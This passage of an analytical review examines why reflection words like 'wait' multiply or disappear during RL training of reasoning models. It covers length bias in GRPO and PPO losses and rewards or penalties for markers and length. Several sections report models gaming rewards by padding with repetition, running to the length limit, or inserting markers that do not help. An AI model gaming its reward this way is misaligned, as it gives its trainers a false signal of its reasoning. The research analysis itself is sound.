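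A model can stop using reflection words but keep the behaviour, because it can move on from a failed attempt without saying that it failed. Early in training on Countdown, the unprimed Qwen model made remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Gandhi and colleagues report that it later dropped these remarks and simply tried one solution after another until it found the right one.

Reflection can grow even under a low length limit. Backtracking spread in the Countdown experiment, where the limit was only 1,024 tokens, a third of the limit in the first mathematics experiment. Whether a response that reflects can finish within the limit matters more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *OctoThinker* after training a Llama model on long reasoning traces. During reinforcement learning, the model's responses grew abruptly and its accuracy fell, until the researchers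 started with a limit of 2,048 tokens and raised it in stages. They measured length and accuracy but did not count reflection markers.

Too little seeding is a less convincing explanation for the loss of "wait". The model lost the word after 64 traces and after 512. With 512, it started out using the word at a higher rate than the OLMo-3 base model, which kept most of its use of the word under a similar GRPO recipe. But a high rate may not mean that a habit is firmly established. OLMo-3 learned the word from far more text during mid-training, so the word may have been tied more closely to how that model solves problems.

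The Countdown and mathematics experiments differ in the model, the task, the algorithm and what was planted, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the outcome. A better test would keep the model and the mathematics problems the same and vary only the planted traces: real corrections that open with "Wait,", the same corrections without the word, and "Wait," before steps that correct nothing. If traces survive training because they are useful, the corrections should last in the first two versions and the empty "Wait," should disappear. If "wait" also disappeared from the first version but the corrections remained, losing the word would not mean that the model had stopped checking its work.

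## Can length bias in the training loss raise marker counts?

Length bias can raise the marker count by making responses longer, but it is unlikely to explain why "wait" multiplied in OLMo-3. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the growth in length to the way GRPO's loss divides by response length, but later papers dispute what effect the division has and whether removing it introduces a different bias.

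### How the division favours long wrong answers

Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO trains a model to increase this quantity:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $o_i$ is one of $G$ responses to a question, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now assigns to token $t$ divided by the probability it assigned when it generated the response. Clipping this ratio to a narrow range around 1 limits how much one batch of responses can change the model.

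At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the update weights each token in proportion to $A_i/|o_i|$. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000. That value is −1/200 = −0.005 for each token in the short answer and −1/2,000 = −0.0005 for each token in the long one. The update therefore discourages a "wait" in the long answer only a tenth as much as one in the short answer.

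This discount applies to every word in the long answer, so it doesn't favour "wait" over other words. If the long answer contains ten times as many uses of "wait" as the short one, the total push against the word is the same in both answers (10 × −0.0005 = −0.005). The division has a clearer effect on when the model stops writing.

Suppose that a model stops with the same probability $q$ at every token, and that training can change only a score that sets $q$ through the logistic function. A response of $L$ tokens contains one decision to stop and $L-1$ decisions to continue. Its push on the score is $A(1-qL)$ without the division and $A(1-qL)/L$ with it. If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, the two wrong answers have these effects:

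| Wrong answer | Push without the division | Push with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | −0.8 | −0.004 |
| 2,000 tokens | +1.0 | +0.0005 |
| Both together | +0.2 | −0.0035 |

A positive push makes the model stop sooner, and a negative one makes it write for longer. Penalising the short answer discourages stopping, while penalising the long answer encourages it, because nearly all of the long answer's tokens were decisions to continue. Without the division, the long answer has slightly more influence, so the model learns to stop sooner. The division gives the short answer eight times as much influence as the long one, so the model learns to write more.

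### Correct answers pull the other way

For correct answers the advantage is positive, so the signs in the table flip. The division then gives short correct answers more influence than long ones and makes the model stop sooner. The effects of two correct answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens would exactly cancel those of the two wrong ones.

In a whole group, the advantages add up to zero. This removes the terms that don't depend on length, and the total push on stopping becomes

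$$\sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i}\ \text{ with the division,}\qquad -q\sum_i A_iL_i\ \text{ without it.}$$

Without the division, responses get longer only if correct answers are longer on average than wrong ones, but with it they can get longer even if the averages are equal. Suppose the two wrong answers, of 200 and 2,000 tokens, share a group with two correct ones of 1,100 tokens each. Both pairs average 1,100 tokens, so the push without the division is zero. With the division, the push is 2/1,100 − 1/200 − 1/2,000, or about −0.0037, and the model learns to write more although extra length brought no extra reward.

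*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that correct and wrong answers contribute roughly equally to a GRPO update, so the length bias has little effect. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, for totals of +5.3 and −5.3. The paper also describes low accuracy leading to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones, but because the totals balance, responses don't have to grow just because most answers are wrong.

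Accuracy still matters because a real model may learn to finish promptly when an attempt is going well and keep writing when it is going badly. Its average length would then depend on how many attempts go badly. However, on questions where every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the bias has no effect.

The same division can even shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to find many objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the division gave their tokens more weight. This pushed the model towards listing fewer objects, so the developers used Dr. GRPO's loss instead.

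### Removing the division

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO replaces the response length with a constant, such as the maximum length. Both runs used R1-Zero's prompt template, questions from the MATH training set and an outcome reward.

Responses grew under both losses while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Liu and colleagues conclude that length bias confounds what others had called the emergence of long reasoning.

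The early growth under Dr. GRPO needs another explanation. In the simple model above, a loss without the division lengthens responses only when correct responses are longer than incorrect ones. That may well be true while a model is still learning to write out its working instead of guessing.

They found the same contrast with Llama-3.2-3B after further pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length rose together, which could look like long reasoning emerging in a model that started out weak at mathematics. Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length.

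These experiments don't isolate the division by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the spread of rewards. That second division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. If the hardest questions get the longest responses, changing their weight could affect length too. A third version that removed only the division by length would separate the two effects.

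Other measurements fit the explanation but are weaker evidence. *R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths on the first 100 questions of the GSM8K test set. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. This 5% increase comes from the few questions the model got wrong, and no matching run removed only the division. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked the length gap between correct and wrong answers during training. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers became much longer than correct ones under two methods, one of which was GRPO with the division.

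Switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. PPO's published objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every batch fills a context of fixed length. In reinforcement learning, response length varies, so dividing by it changes how much each response counts.

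### Does token averaging remove the bias or add one?

Many newer recipes, like the Allen Institute's, divide the loss by the total number of tokens in a group or batch instead of using GRPO's original division or Dr. GRPO's constant. This method is known as token averaging. *λ-GRPO* (2025) writes GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the token-averaged DAPO as one objective in which only the weight of each response changes. Within a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor, so both weight every token equally.

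Developers disagree about whether averaging the loss over tokens causes length bias or prevents it. *Olmo 3* gives avoiding length bias as the reason for averaging over tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, instead recommends averaging within each response first to remove the bias. It says token averaging lets long responses dominate the loss and "quietly rewards length independent of correctness".

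Long responses dominate a token-averaged loss, but if they are mostly wrong, their extra weight makes the model stop sooner. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a reward for the correct part of a failed attempt, defines a GRPO group's "length mass" as its net pressure towards longer responses, and shows that this is positive only when correct responses are longer than wrong ones. The simple stopping model gives the same rule for losses that weight all tokens equally. With GRPO's original division, responses can still grow when correct and wrong ones have the same average length, as in the example above.

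Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, identify a different problem with token averaging. Let $k$ of $G$ answers be correct, let $N$ be the total number of tokens in the group, and let $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ be the average lengths of correct and wrong answers. The objective is then proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

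where $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,000, the wrong answers as a whole have twice as much weight. GRPO's original division gives the two sides equal weight, but gives long answers less weight per token.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, wrong answers were systematically longer and came to dominate the token-averaged loss, which drifted far above zero. The loss stayed near zero when the researchers averaged within each response first. Token averaging reached higher peak accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where response lengths varied widely, but averaging within responses ended up more accurate on Qwen3-1.7B, where the gap between correct and wrong answers was larger.

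Their own method averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then combines the two averages, weighting each by its number of answers. Accuracy fell less late in training with this method. On one problem set, the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell from a peak of 48.4% to 43.5% with token averaging, but only from 48.8% to 46.4% with the new method.

A loss cannot both follow the average reward without bias and give every response equal total weight, unless all responses are equally long. To avoid bias, it must give every token the same weight, so a response of 2,000 tokens has ten times the total weight of one with 200. To give the two responses equal total weight, it must divide by length, which reintroduces the bias. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, reduces bias but makes updates noisier.

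### Why PPO can lengthen wrong answers

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree that reinforcement learning lengthens wrong answers but dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation. They object that a longer response adds terms to the loss sum as well as increasing the divisor. This is true, and it gives every response the same total weight under GRPO. But it doesn't refute the argument about individual tokens, because each token still has less weight in a longer response.

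They also argue that under GRPO, when the advantage is negative, making the response's final token less likely reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. But the loss also penalises all the tokens that continued the response. In the stopping model, the combined effect of these tokens outweighs that of the final token in the 2,000-token wrong answer, so the model learns to stop sooner. A negative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee longer responses.

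They identify a separate source of length bias in PPO, where a setting called $\lambda$ controls how far credit for the final reward spreads back through the text. If the second network's estimate of the final reward barely changes over the response, a token $d$ places before the end has an advantage of about $\lambda^d R$, where $R$ is the reward minus the network's last estimate.

At the common setting of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets only about 0.6% of the final token's credit. The advantages add up to about $20R$ in any long response. Averaged over the response's length $T$, the loss is then about

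$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

If $R$ is −1, the loss is about 0.1 for a 200-token response and 0.01 for a 2,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

To test this, the researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces and trained it on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer, which the researchers call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth.

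The correlation is less informative than it seems because their formula divides by $T$, which makes the loss smaller for longer responses, whatever made them longer. Liu and colleagues consider this same division a coding error in PPO. If the code divided by a constant instead, long and short responses would have the same loss under the formula.

But PPO could lengthen wrong answers even without the division, because it concentrates the penalty on the last few tokens. Those include the decision to stop, while most of the decisions to continue receive almost no penalty. In the stopping model, with $q$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\lambda$ at 0.95, the push on stopping is about $0.98R$ however long the response is, so every wrong answer with a negative $R$ discourages stopping.

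This pressure should fade as the second network learns to predict the reward. Once it predicts −0.5 for a problem that always earns −0.5, $R$ is zero. Fatemi and colleagues' theorem assumes that $R$ keeps the same sign as the reward, which may not hold for long when training on four unsolvable problems.

### From longer responses to more markers

We can only infer that length bias raises reflection marker counts, because Liu and colleagues looked for self-reflection in base models and in R1-Zero, but not in the models they trained with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The inference is reasonable if the model already writes markers, because the marker count is the response length multiplied by the rate at which markers appear.

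The size of the effect depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose half the answers are wrong, the bias doubles their length from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and correct answers stay at 1,000. The average response grows from 1,500 to 2,500 tokens, so the marker count rises 1.67-fold if the number of markers per token stays constant. If only a fifth of the answers are wrong, the same doubling raises the count 1.33-fold. An effect confined to wrong answers therefore shrinks as the model improves, whereas R1-Zero's count of reflective words rose along with its accuracy.

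The lengths of R1-Zero's answers also count against such an explanation, because its correct and wrong answers were both about eight times as long as its base model's. If the division had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown much more than correct ones. Liu and colleagues left out responses that hit the length limit, many of which may have been wrong, so the true difference could be larger. A habit of writing long answers could also spread from wrong answers to correct ones. Even so, a bias that favours short correct answers does not easily explain why correct answers grew eightfold.

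Kou and colleagues measured "wait" in models trained with different losses, which makes it possible to compare the word's rate by loss type:

| Trained model | Base model | What the loss divides by | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | a constant | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | all tokens in the group | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | all tokens in the group | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
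| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | each response's length | below 0.01 | 0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | each response's length | 0 | below 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero 7B | OLMo-3 7B | all tokens in the batch (probably) | 4.94 | 12.4 |

The rates are per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues trained their own model, Oat-Zero, with Dr. GRPO. SimpleRL-Zoo's model seems a natural comparison because it was trained from the same base with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 79.8% for Oat-Zero and from 43.0% to 75.6% for SimpleRL-Zoo's model, and neither model wrote "wait".

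But that comparison doesn't test the effect of dividing by response length, because neither loss does this. SimpleRL-Zoo's objective, which Zeng and colleagues describe as "length-rectified", divides by the total number of tokens in the group. So we can't reliably tell from the algorithm's name whether a run had the length bias.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's PPO code divided the loss by response length, and its responses grew considerably during training, but "wait" remained almost absent. So length bias is not enough to introduce the word when the base model rarely writes it. We can't tell from the table whether the bias increased other expressions that these models use more readily, such as "however" or "let's check".

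In OLMo-3, by contrast, "wait" became 2.5 times as frequent per token during the RL-Zero run, which probably averaged the loss over tokens to avoid length bias, instead of dividing by response length. *Olmo 3* describes this averaging as part of the Allen Institute's general reinforcement learning method.

Token averaging may even have discouraged the use of "wait". If wrong answers were longer than correct ones and contained "wait" more often, the loss would have penalised those uses at full weight, whereas GRPO's original division by length would have reduced the penalty. The division could protect the marker rate as well as the response length only when markers cluster in long failed attempts. Even then, it would weaken the penalty but could not turn it into a reward.

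The averaging rule may not explain why Kou and colleagues' recipe didn't make "wait" more frequent when they started from the same base model. They trained with verl, a widely used software library, and didn't specify how they averaged the loss. Huang and colleagues note that verl averages over tokens by default. If Kou and colleagues kept that setting, two recipes with nearly the same averaging rule had opposite effects on how often the model used "wait".

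A direct test would be to train the OLMo-3 base model twice, with and without the division by response length, and keep everything else the same. If the division affects markers only by making responses longer, the marker count should grow more in the run with the division, but the rate per 1,000 tokens should be about the same in both.

### Amplification without a useful reward

A base model's habits may also grow for reasons unrelated to length or correctness. Kou and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (2026), by Shao, Li and colleagues, as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies a base model's behaviours even when the reward is random or otherwise an unreliable sign of whether the answer is right.

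Random rewards rule out the possibility that training favours markers because they are useful. If a coin toss decides the reward, markers can't be more common in rewarded responses except by chance. Long and short responses are also equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the updates cancel on average whether or not the loss is divided by length. Any steady rise in marker counts must therefore come from some other part of the optimiser.

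Clipping could be that part. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the loss stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. A token at 1% reaches this cap at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 108%. When a model takes several update steps on the same responses, clipping can therefore hold back increases in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones. Even random rewards could then strengthen what the model already tends to write.

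A word can be rare in the text as a whole but likely at particular points. OLMo-3's base model nearly always puts "wait" at the start of a sentence, and after some steps "wait" may be the most likely next word. Clipping could make it even more likely there without improving accuracy. In Qwen2.5, which almost never writes "wait", the clipping cap would more often limit increases in the word's probability.

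This fits the different outcomes in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, but it doesn't explain why only one of the two recipes applied to OLMo-3 made "wait" more frequent. The Allen Institute's recipe also raises the upper clipping limit, a change called "clip-higher" that lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. Training OLMo-3 with random rewards under both clipping settings and counting "wait" would show how much of the rise happens without a useful reward.

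## What happens when the reward pays for reflection words or for length?

A reward for reflection words should make them more frequent, because the model can earn it by writing them. Few experiments measure this directly, since developers who add such a reward usually report accuracy and response length, not how often the words appear. Rewarding length increases reflection words less reliably. In one experiment, it produced repetitive text, and the word "alternatively" became rarer. R1-Zero's reward included neither bonus, so these results apply to other training recipes.

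### A bonus for each marker

As part of the STILL-3 project, Chen and colleagues tried a reflection bonus on a fine-tuned model. They counted five words in each response ("however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively") and used the reward

$$R_i = \frac{\min(A_i, 20)}{20} + C_i$$

where $A_i$ is the number of these words in response $i$, and $C_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each word adds 0.05 until the response contains 20 of them. The cap was meant to keep the model from learning to write nothing but keywords.

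A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one under this formula. A correct answer with no markers gets 1, while a wrong answer with 20 gets 0. But the bonus can still dominate the update when all the answers in a group are wrong. If one wrong answer has 2 markers and another has 4, their rewards are −0.9 and −0.8, with a mean of −0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If training normalises rewards within the group, as GRPO does, their advantages are −1 and +1.

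An outcome reward alone would have given both answers an advantage of zero, so the model would have learned nothing from the pair. With the bonus, training makes every token of the second answer more likely, including the mistake, and does so as strongly as it typically would for a correct answer.

The bonus matters much less when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. If two correct answers with 2 and 4 markers are added to the two wrong ones, the correct answers have advantages of about 0.95 and 1.05. Two extra markers now raise the advantage by about 0.1 instead of 2.

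Groups in which every answer is wrong are common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong 43% of the time. On an easy problem that it solves 90% of the time, it will get all eight right just as often. In both cases the marker count decides which responses training favours, so a small bonus can have a large effect on problems where correctness provides little signal.

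We don't know whether the bonus multiplied the five words. Chen and colleagues plot training accuracy, response length and the share of responses that finished within the limit, but they don't report how often the words appeared in this run. They describe the bonus as encouraging more reasoning actions but don't show that it did.

The cap may even have made the bonus ineffective. *REA-RL* measured markers in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. On MATH-500, the model wrote about one marker every 108 tokens, and its responses averaged 3,893 tokens, or roughly 36 markers each. *REA-RL*'s word list differs slightly from Chen and colleagues', but a model that wrote similar responses would exceed the cap of 20 in many of them before training began. Those responses would all earn the full bonus, so it would not favor any of them over the others.

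### The word bonus against rewards for length

Chen and colleagues compared the word bonus with four other ways of encouraging longer responses. They worried that ordinary training might teach the model to be brief, because correct responses tend to be shorter. On MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces averaged 3,792 tokens in its correct responses and 10,485 in its wrong ones.

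One of the four methods trained the model only on questions where correct responses were longer on average than wrong ones. Another picked the longest correct response and the shortest wrong one, and used them only if the correct one was longer. A third left unfinished responses out of training, so the model was no longer penalised for running past the limit. The fourth rewarded length directly, replacing the marker term in the reward with $L_i/L_{\max}$, the response's length as a share of the maximum.

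Responses grew longer under all five methods. The direct length reward lengthened them most, and leaving out unfinished responses lengthened them only slightly. Accuracy fell under every method except the word bonus. The researchers read the outputs and found that fewer responses finished as length grew, so more questions went unanswered. They conclude that longer responses are a consequence of better reasoning, not a cause of it, and that rewarding length encourages reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

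A short calculation suggests why the direct length reward did more harm than the word bonus. Suppose the model could stop after using a share $x$ of the length limit, with probability $p$ that its answer is correct. Its expected reward for stopping is

$$x + p - (1-p) = x + 2p - 1$$

If the model runs to the limit without answering, and training counts that as a wrong answer, it earns the full length bonus of 1 and a correctness score of −1, for a total of 0. Running on therefore earns more on average than answering now whenever $p$, the chance that its answer is right, is below $(1-x)/2$, where $x$ is the fraction of the limit already used. A model that has used a quarter of the limit earns more by stopping only if its answer has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. It would earn still more by adding padding and answering just before the limit, but if it misjudges the limit, it is cut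 off before it answers.

The word bonus creates a similar pressure only until the response contains 20 markers. After that, stopping yields an average reward of $2p$ and running on yields 0, so stopping is never worse. This may be why accuracy held up under the word bonus. The result therefore shows only that rewarding up to 20 markers did no obvious damage, not that the markers helped.

Up to the cap, the word bonus also rewards length, because it depends on the number of markers rather than their rate. A model that writes one marker every 100 tokens can raise its reward by writing up to 2,000 tokens in its usual style. But inserting extra markers takes fewer tokens. One extra "but" adds 0.05 to the reward with a single token, whereas the length reward gives that much only for text that fills 5% of the limit. A rise in markers under the bonus could come from either strategy, and response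 length alone is not enough to tell which.

### Longer text with fewer markers

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first used an outcome reward to train two models that had been fine-tuned on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Both models' responses grew until many hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. To control this growth, the researchers designed a length reward that depends on whether the answer is correct. Correct answers get a higher reward when they are short, wrong answers get a smaller penalty when they are long, and responses that reach the limit get a separate penalty.

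The reward follows a cosine curve between its values at length zero, $r_0$, and at the limit, $r_L$:

$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Correct and wrong answers have different values of $r_0$ and $r_L$. The reward was meant to make the model think longer when it is unlikely to be right, and it made response length and accuracy more stable in a Llama-3.1-8B model.

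The same rule also rewards padding in failed attempts. If a wrong answer gets −1 at length zero and 0 just below the limit, one that uses a quarter of the limit gets about −0.85, and one that uses three quarters gets about −0.15. The extra text raises the reward whether it contains a new approach or repeats the same sentence.

With enough training, the Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions through repetition instead of learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues also counted "alternatively," as a sign that the model was trying another approach, and found that the count fell. Since the responses grew, the rate per 1,000 tokens must have fallen even faster. They tracked only this one word, so "wait" may have behaved differently.

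They added a penalty for repeated sequences of words, which worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves instead of the whole response. The model then gave shorter responses and scored higher on the benchmarks, which suggests that much of the extra length had been useless.

Response length also depends on how the length reward treats correct answers. When Yeo and colleagues rewarded long correct answers more than short ones, response length increased sharply. It also increased when they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones. They compare this to risk aversion, because the model then needs to be more confident before it gains by committing to an answer.

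Yeo and colleagues also made "alternatively," more common without rewarding words or length, by lowering PPO's discount factor $\gamma$ for the correctness reward. This factor reduces the credit that a token gets for a later reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a token 500 places before the reward gets less than 1% of the credit. With a lower factor, the model switched approaches more often, quickly giving up on any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer, and its accuracy fell. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the early steps towards a correct answer no longer received enough credit.

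Yeo and colleagues also applied PPO with an outcome reward directly to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but "wait", "alternatively" and "recheck" did not become noticeably more common. Response length dipped and then recovered, but never exceeded the base model's. Other zero-RL runs from Qwen2.5 models also raised accuracy without bringing out "wait".

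### Bonuses that resist padding

A reward can discourage padding by paying for the marker rate instead of the count. *REA-RL* does this with a term that keeps the model from dropping reflection altogether as its responses get shorter:

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \min\left(0,\ \frac{D_i}{D_{0.2}}-1\right)$$

Here $D_i$ is the density of markers in a response (the number of markers divided by the number of tokens), and the threshold $D_{0.2}$ is the 20th percentile of that density in the training data. A response at half the threshold loses 0.5, and one with no markers loses 1. A response above the threshold isn't penalized, so a model that already writes enough markers gains nothing by adding more. Padding with ordinary text doesn't help, because it lowers the density.

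The researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces and trained it with GRPO under several rewards. They reported the average number of tokens between markers, from which the rates below follow:

| Reward | Markers per 1,000 tokens, GSM8K | Markers per 1,000 tokens, AIME 2024 | Relative length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 9.5 | 11.8 | 100% | 80.4% |
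| Correctness | 10.3 | 12.2 | 102% | 81.2% |
| Correctness and brevity | 1.2 | 10.1 | 57% | 76.9% |
| Correctness, revised brevity reward and reflection term | 7.1 | 11.6 | 72% | 82.1% |

The last two columns are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Training on correctness alone barely changed the marker rate. Rewarding short responses cut it by nearly 90% on GSM8K's grade-school problems but only slightly on the much harder AIME problems. So a length reward can change the marker rate as well as the length, at least when it favours short responses. The model seems to have kept its markers on problems where it might have missed the correctness reward without them.

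With the reflection term, the rate on GSM8K recovered to 7.1, still below its starting level. The term kept markers from disappearing but did not fully restore them, as expected from a penalty that stops at a low threshold. A bonus of this kind could therefore hide a fall in the marker rate, but it is unlikely to cause a large rise in a model that already reflects often.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reflection term, because the last run also stopped rewarding wrong answers for being short. That change alone could have preserved some reflection on problems the model got wrong.

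Jiang, Fan and colleagues take a different approach in *OPERA* (2026), which pays for a marker only if the reasoning around it makes progress. They designed the reward for tasks such as creative writing, where there is no single correct answer to check. For each task, they have a reference response written in advance. They split the model's reasoning into steps and measure how likely the reference is, given the prompt and the reasoning so far. A step counts if it contains a marker and makes the reference more likely than it was after the previous step:

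$$R_{\text{self}} = \tanh\left(\frac{n}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps that count, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the reward levels off. If $\tau$ is 3, the reward for three such steps is 0.76, and three more add only 0.20, so the model has little incentive to keep adding reflections after the first few.

The model can still be rewarded for using a marker that didn't help. If a step would have made the reference more likely anyway, starting it with "wait" is enough to get the reward. A tiny increase in probability also counts as much as a large one. Jiang and colleagues ignore the size of the increase to keep the model from exploiting chance fluctuations, but a model that put a marker in every step could still receive the reward whenever the probability happened to rise.

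Their full reward also compares how likely the reference is after each complete response in a group. To see what each part contributed, they trained Qwen3-8B without one or the other:

| Training | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Both parts | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |
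| Without the marker reward | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Marker reward only | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |

Adding the marker reward to the group comparison helped mainly on one of the four tests, HelloBench generation. Used alone, the marker reward left the model worse on two tests than it was before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suspect that rewarding the process alone encourages superficial overthinking. The results cover writing quality but not marker counts or response lengths, so they don't show how much the reward changed the model's vocabulary. For mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues rewarded only correctness.

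Satori, a 7-billion-parameter model by Shen and colleagues (2025), combines a reflection bonus with earlier fine-tuning. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model first learned a format for reflecting and exploring alternatives, then went through reinforcement learning. So it could already reflect after fine-tuning. To measure what the bonus added, one would need to train the fine-tuned model with and without the bonus.

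### Penalising reflection

If a reward can make markers more common, a penalty should make them rarer. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalised both markers and length in models fine-tuned on R1's traces. Their reward for a correct answer is

$$r = 1 - \alpha_1 f(\text{markers}) - \alpha_2 f(\text{length})$$

and a wrong answer gets 0. The function $f$ compares a response with the correct responses in the batch and turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A response with an average number of markers gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation above average gets 0.73. The weight $\alpha_1$ is 0.05 for responses with up to 40 markers, 0.10 for those with up to 80, and 0.15 beyond that. The two weights always add up to 0.2, so responses with more markers get a larger marker penalty and a smaller length penalty.

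Yu and colleagues used an algorithm called RLOO because they considered GRPO unstable with length penalties. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, but doesn't divide by the spread. In the earlier example of two wrong answers with rewards of −0.9 and −0.8, the advantages would be −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −1 and +1. A small bonus or penalty therefore stays small even when every answer in the group is equally right or wrong.

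The models wrote steadily fewer markers during training. Their responses also became much shorter, by 53.1% on average for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Even if that model had kept writing markers at the same rate, its count would have fallen by about half, so the lower count doesn't by itself show that the model became less likely to write a marker at any given point.

To separate the two penalties, Yu and colleagues trained the smaller model with different combinations:

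| Penalties | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and length, adaptive weights | +5.8 | −53.1% |
| Markers only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| Length only, weight 0.05 | +1.4 | −58.1% |
| Markers and length, both weights fixed at 0.1 | +5.5 | −47.5% |

The marker penalty alone shortened responses by almost a third, so removing reflection also removes other text. This makes sense if a marker usually introduces several sentences of rechecking. The length penalty alone shortened responses the most but improved accuracy much less. The results cover only accuracy and length, so it is unclear how much each penalty alone reduced the markers.

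Shorter reasoning could have raised accuracy by helping more responses finish, even if reflection had not been harmful. The original model's responses to AIME problems averaged over 12,000 tokens, and the evaluation allowed only about 16,000. The table also has no run with correctness as the only reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from further training. The run with only a length penalty used a smaller total weight than the full method, so the missing marker penalty isn't the only difference between them.

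A model penalised for using reflection words could also stop writing "wait" but still check its work, as may have happened with the planted "wait" in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

### Prompts that ask for "wait"

Prompts can also introduce reflection words, an effect that is easy to overlook because the prompt isn't part of the reward. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with two prompts. The short one resembled R1-Zero's and only asked the model to think before answering. The long one told the model to verify its steps, revisit earlier ones and use "casual, genuine phrases" such as "Hmm", "Wait", "Alternatively", "double check" and "rethink".

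The 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate with the short prompt, perhaps because it was too small to follow the detailed instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well with both, but wrote shorter responses with the long prompt. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed guidance makes reasoning more efficient. They didn't compare how often the models used the suggested words, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of those words the prompt added or whether the models still used them after training.

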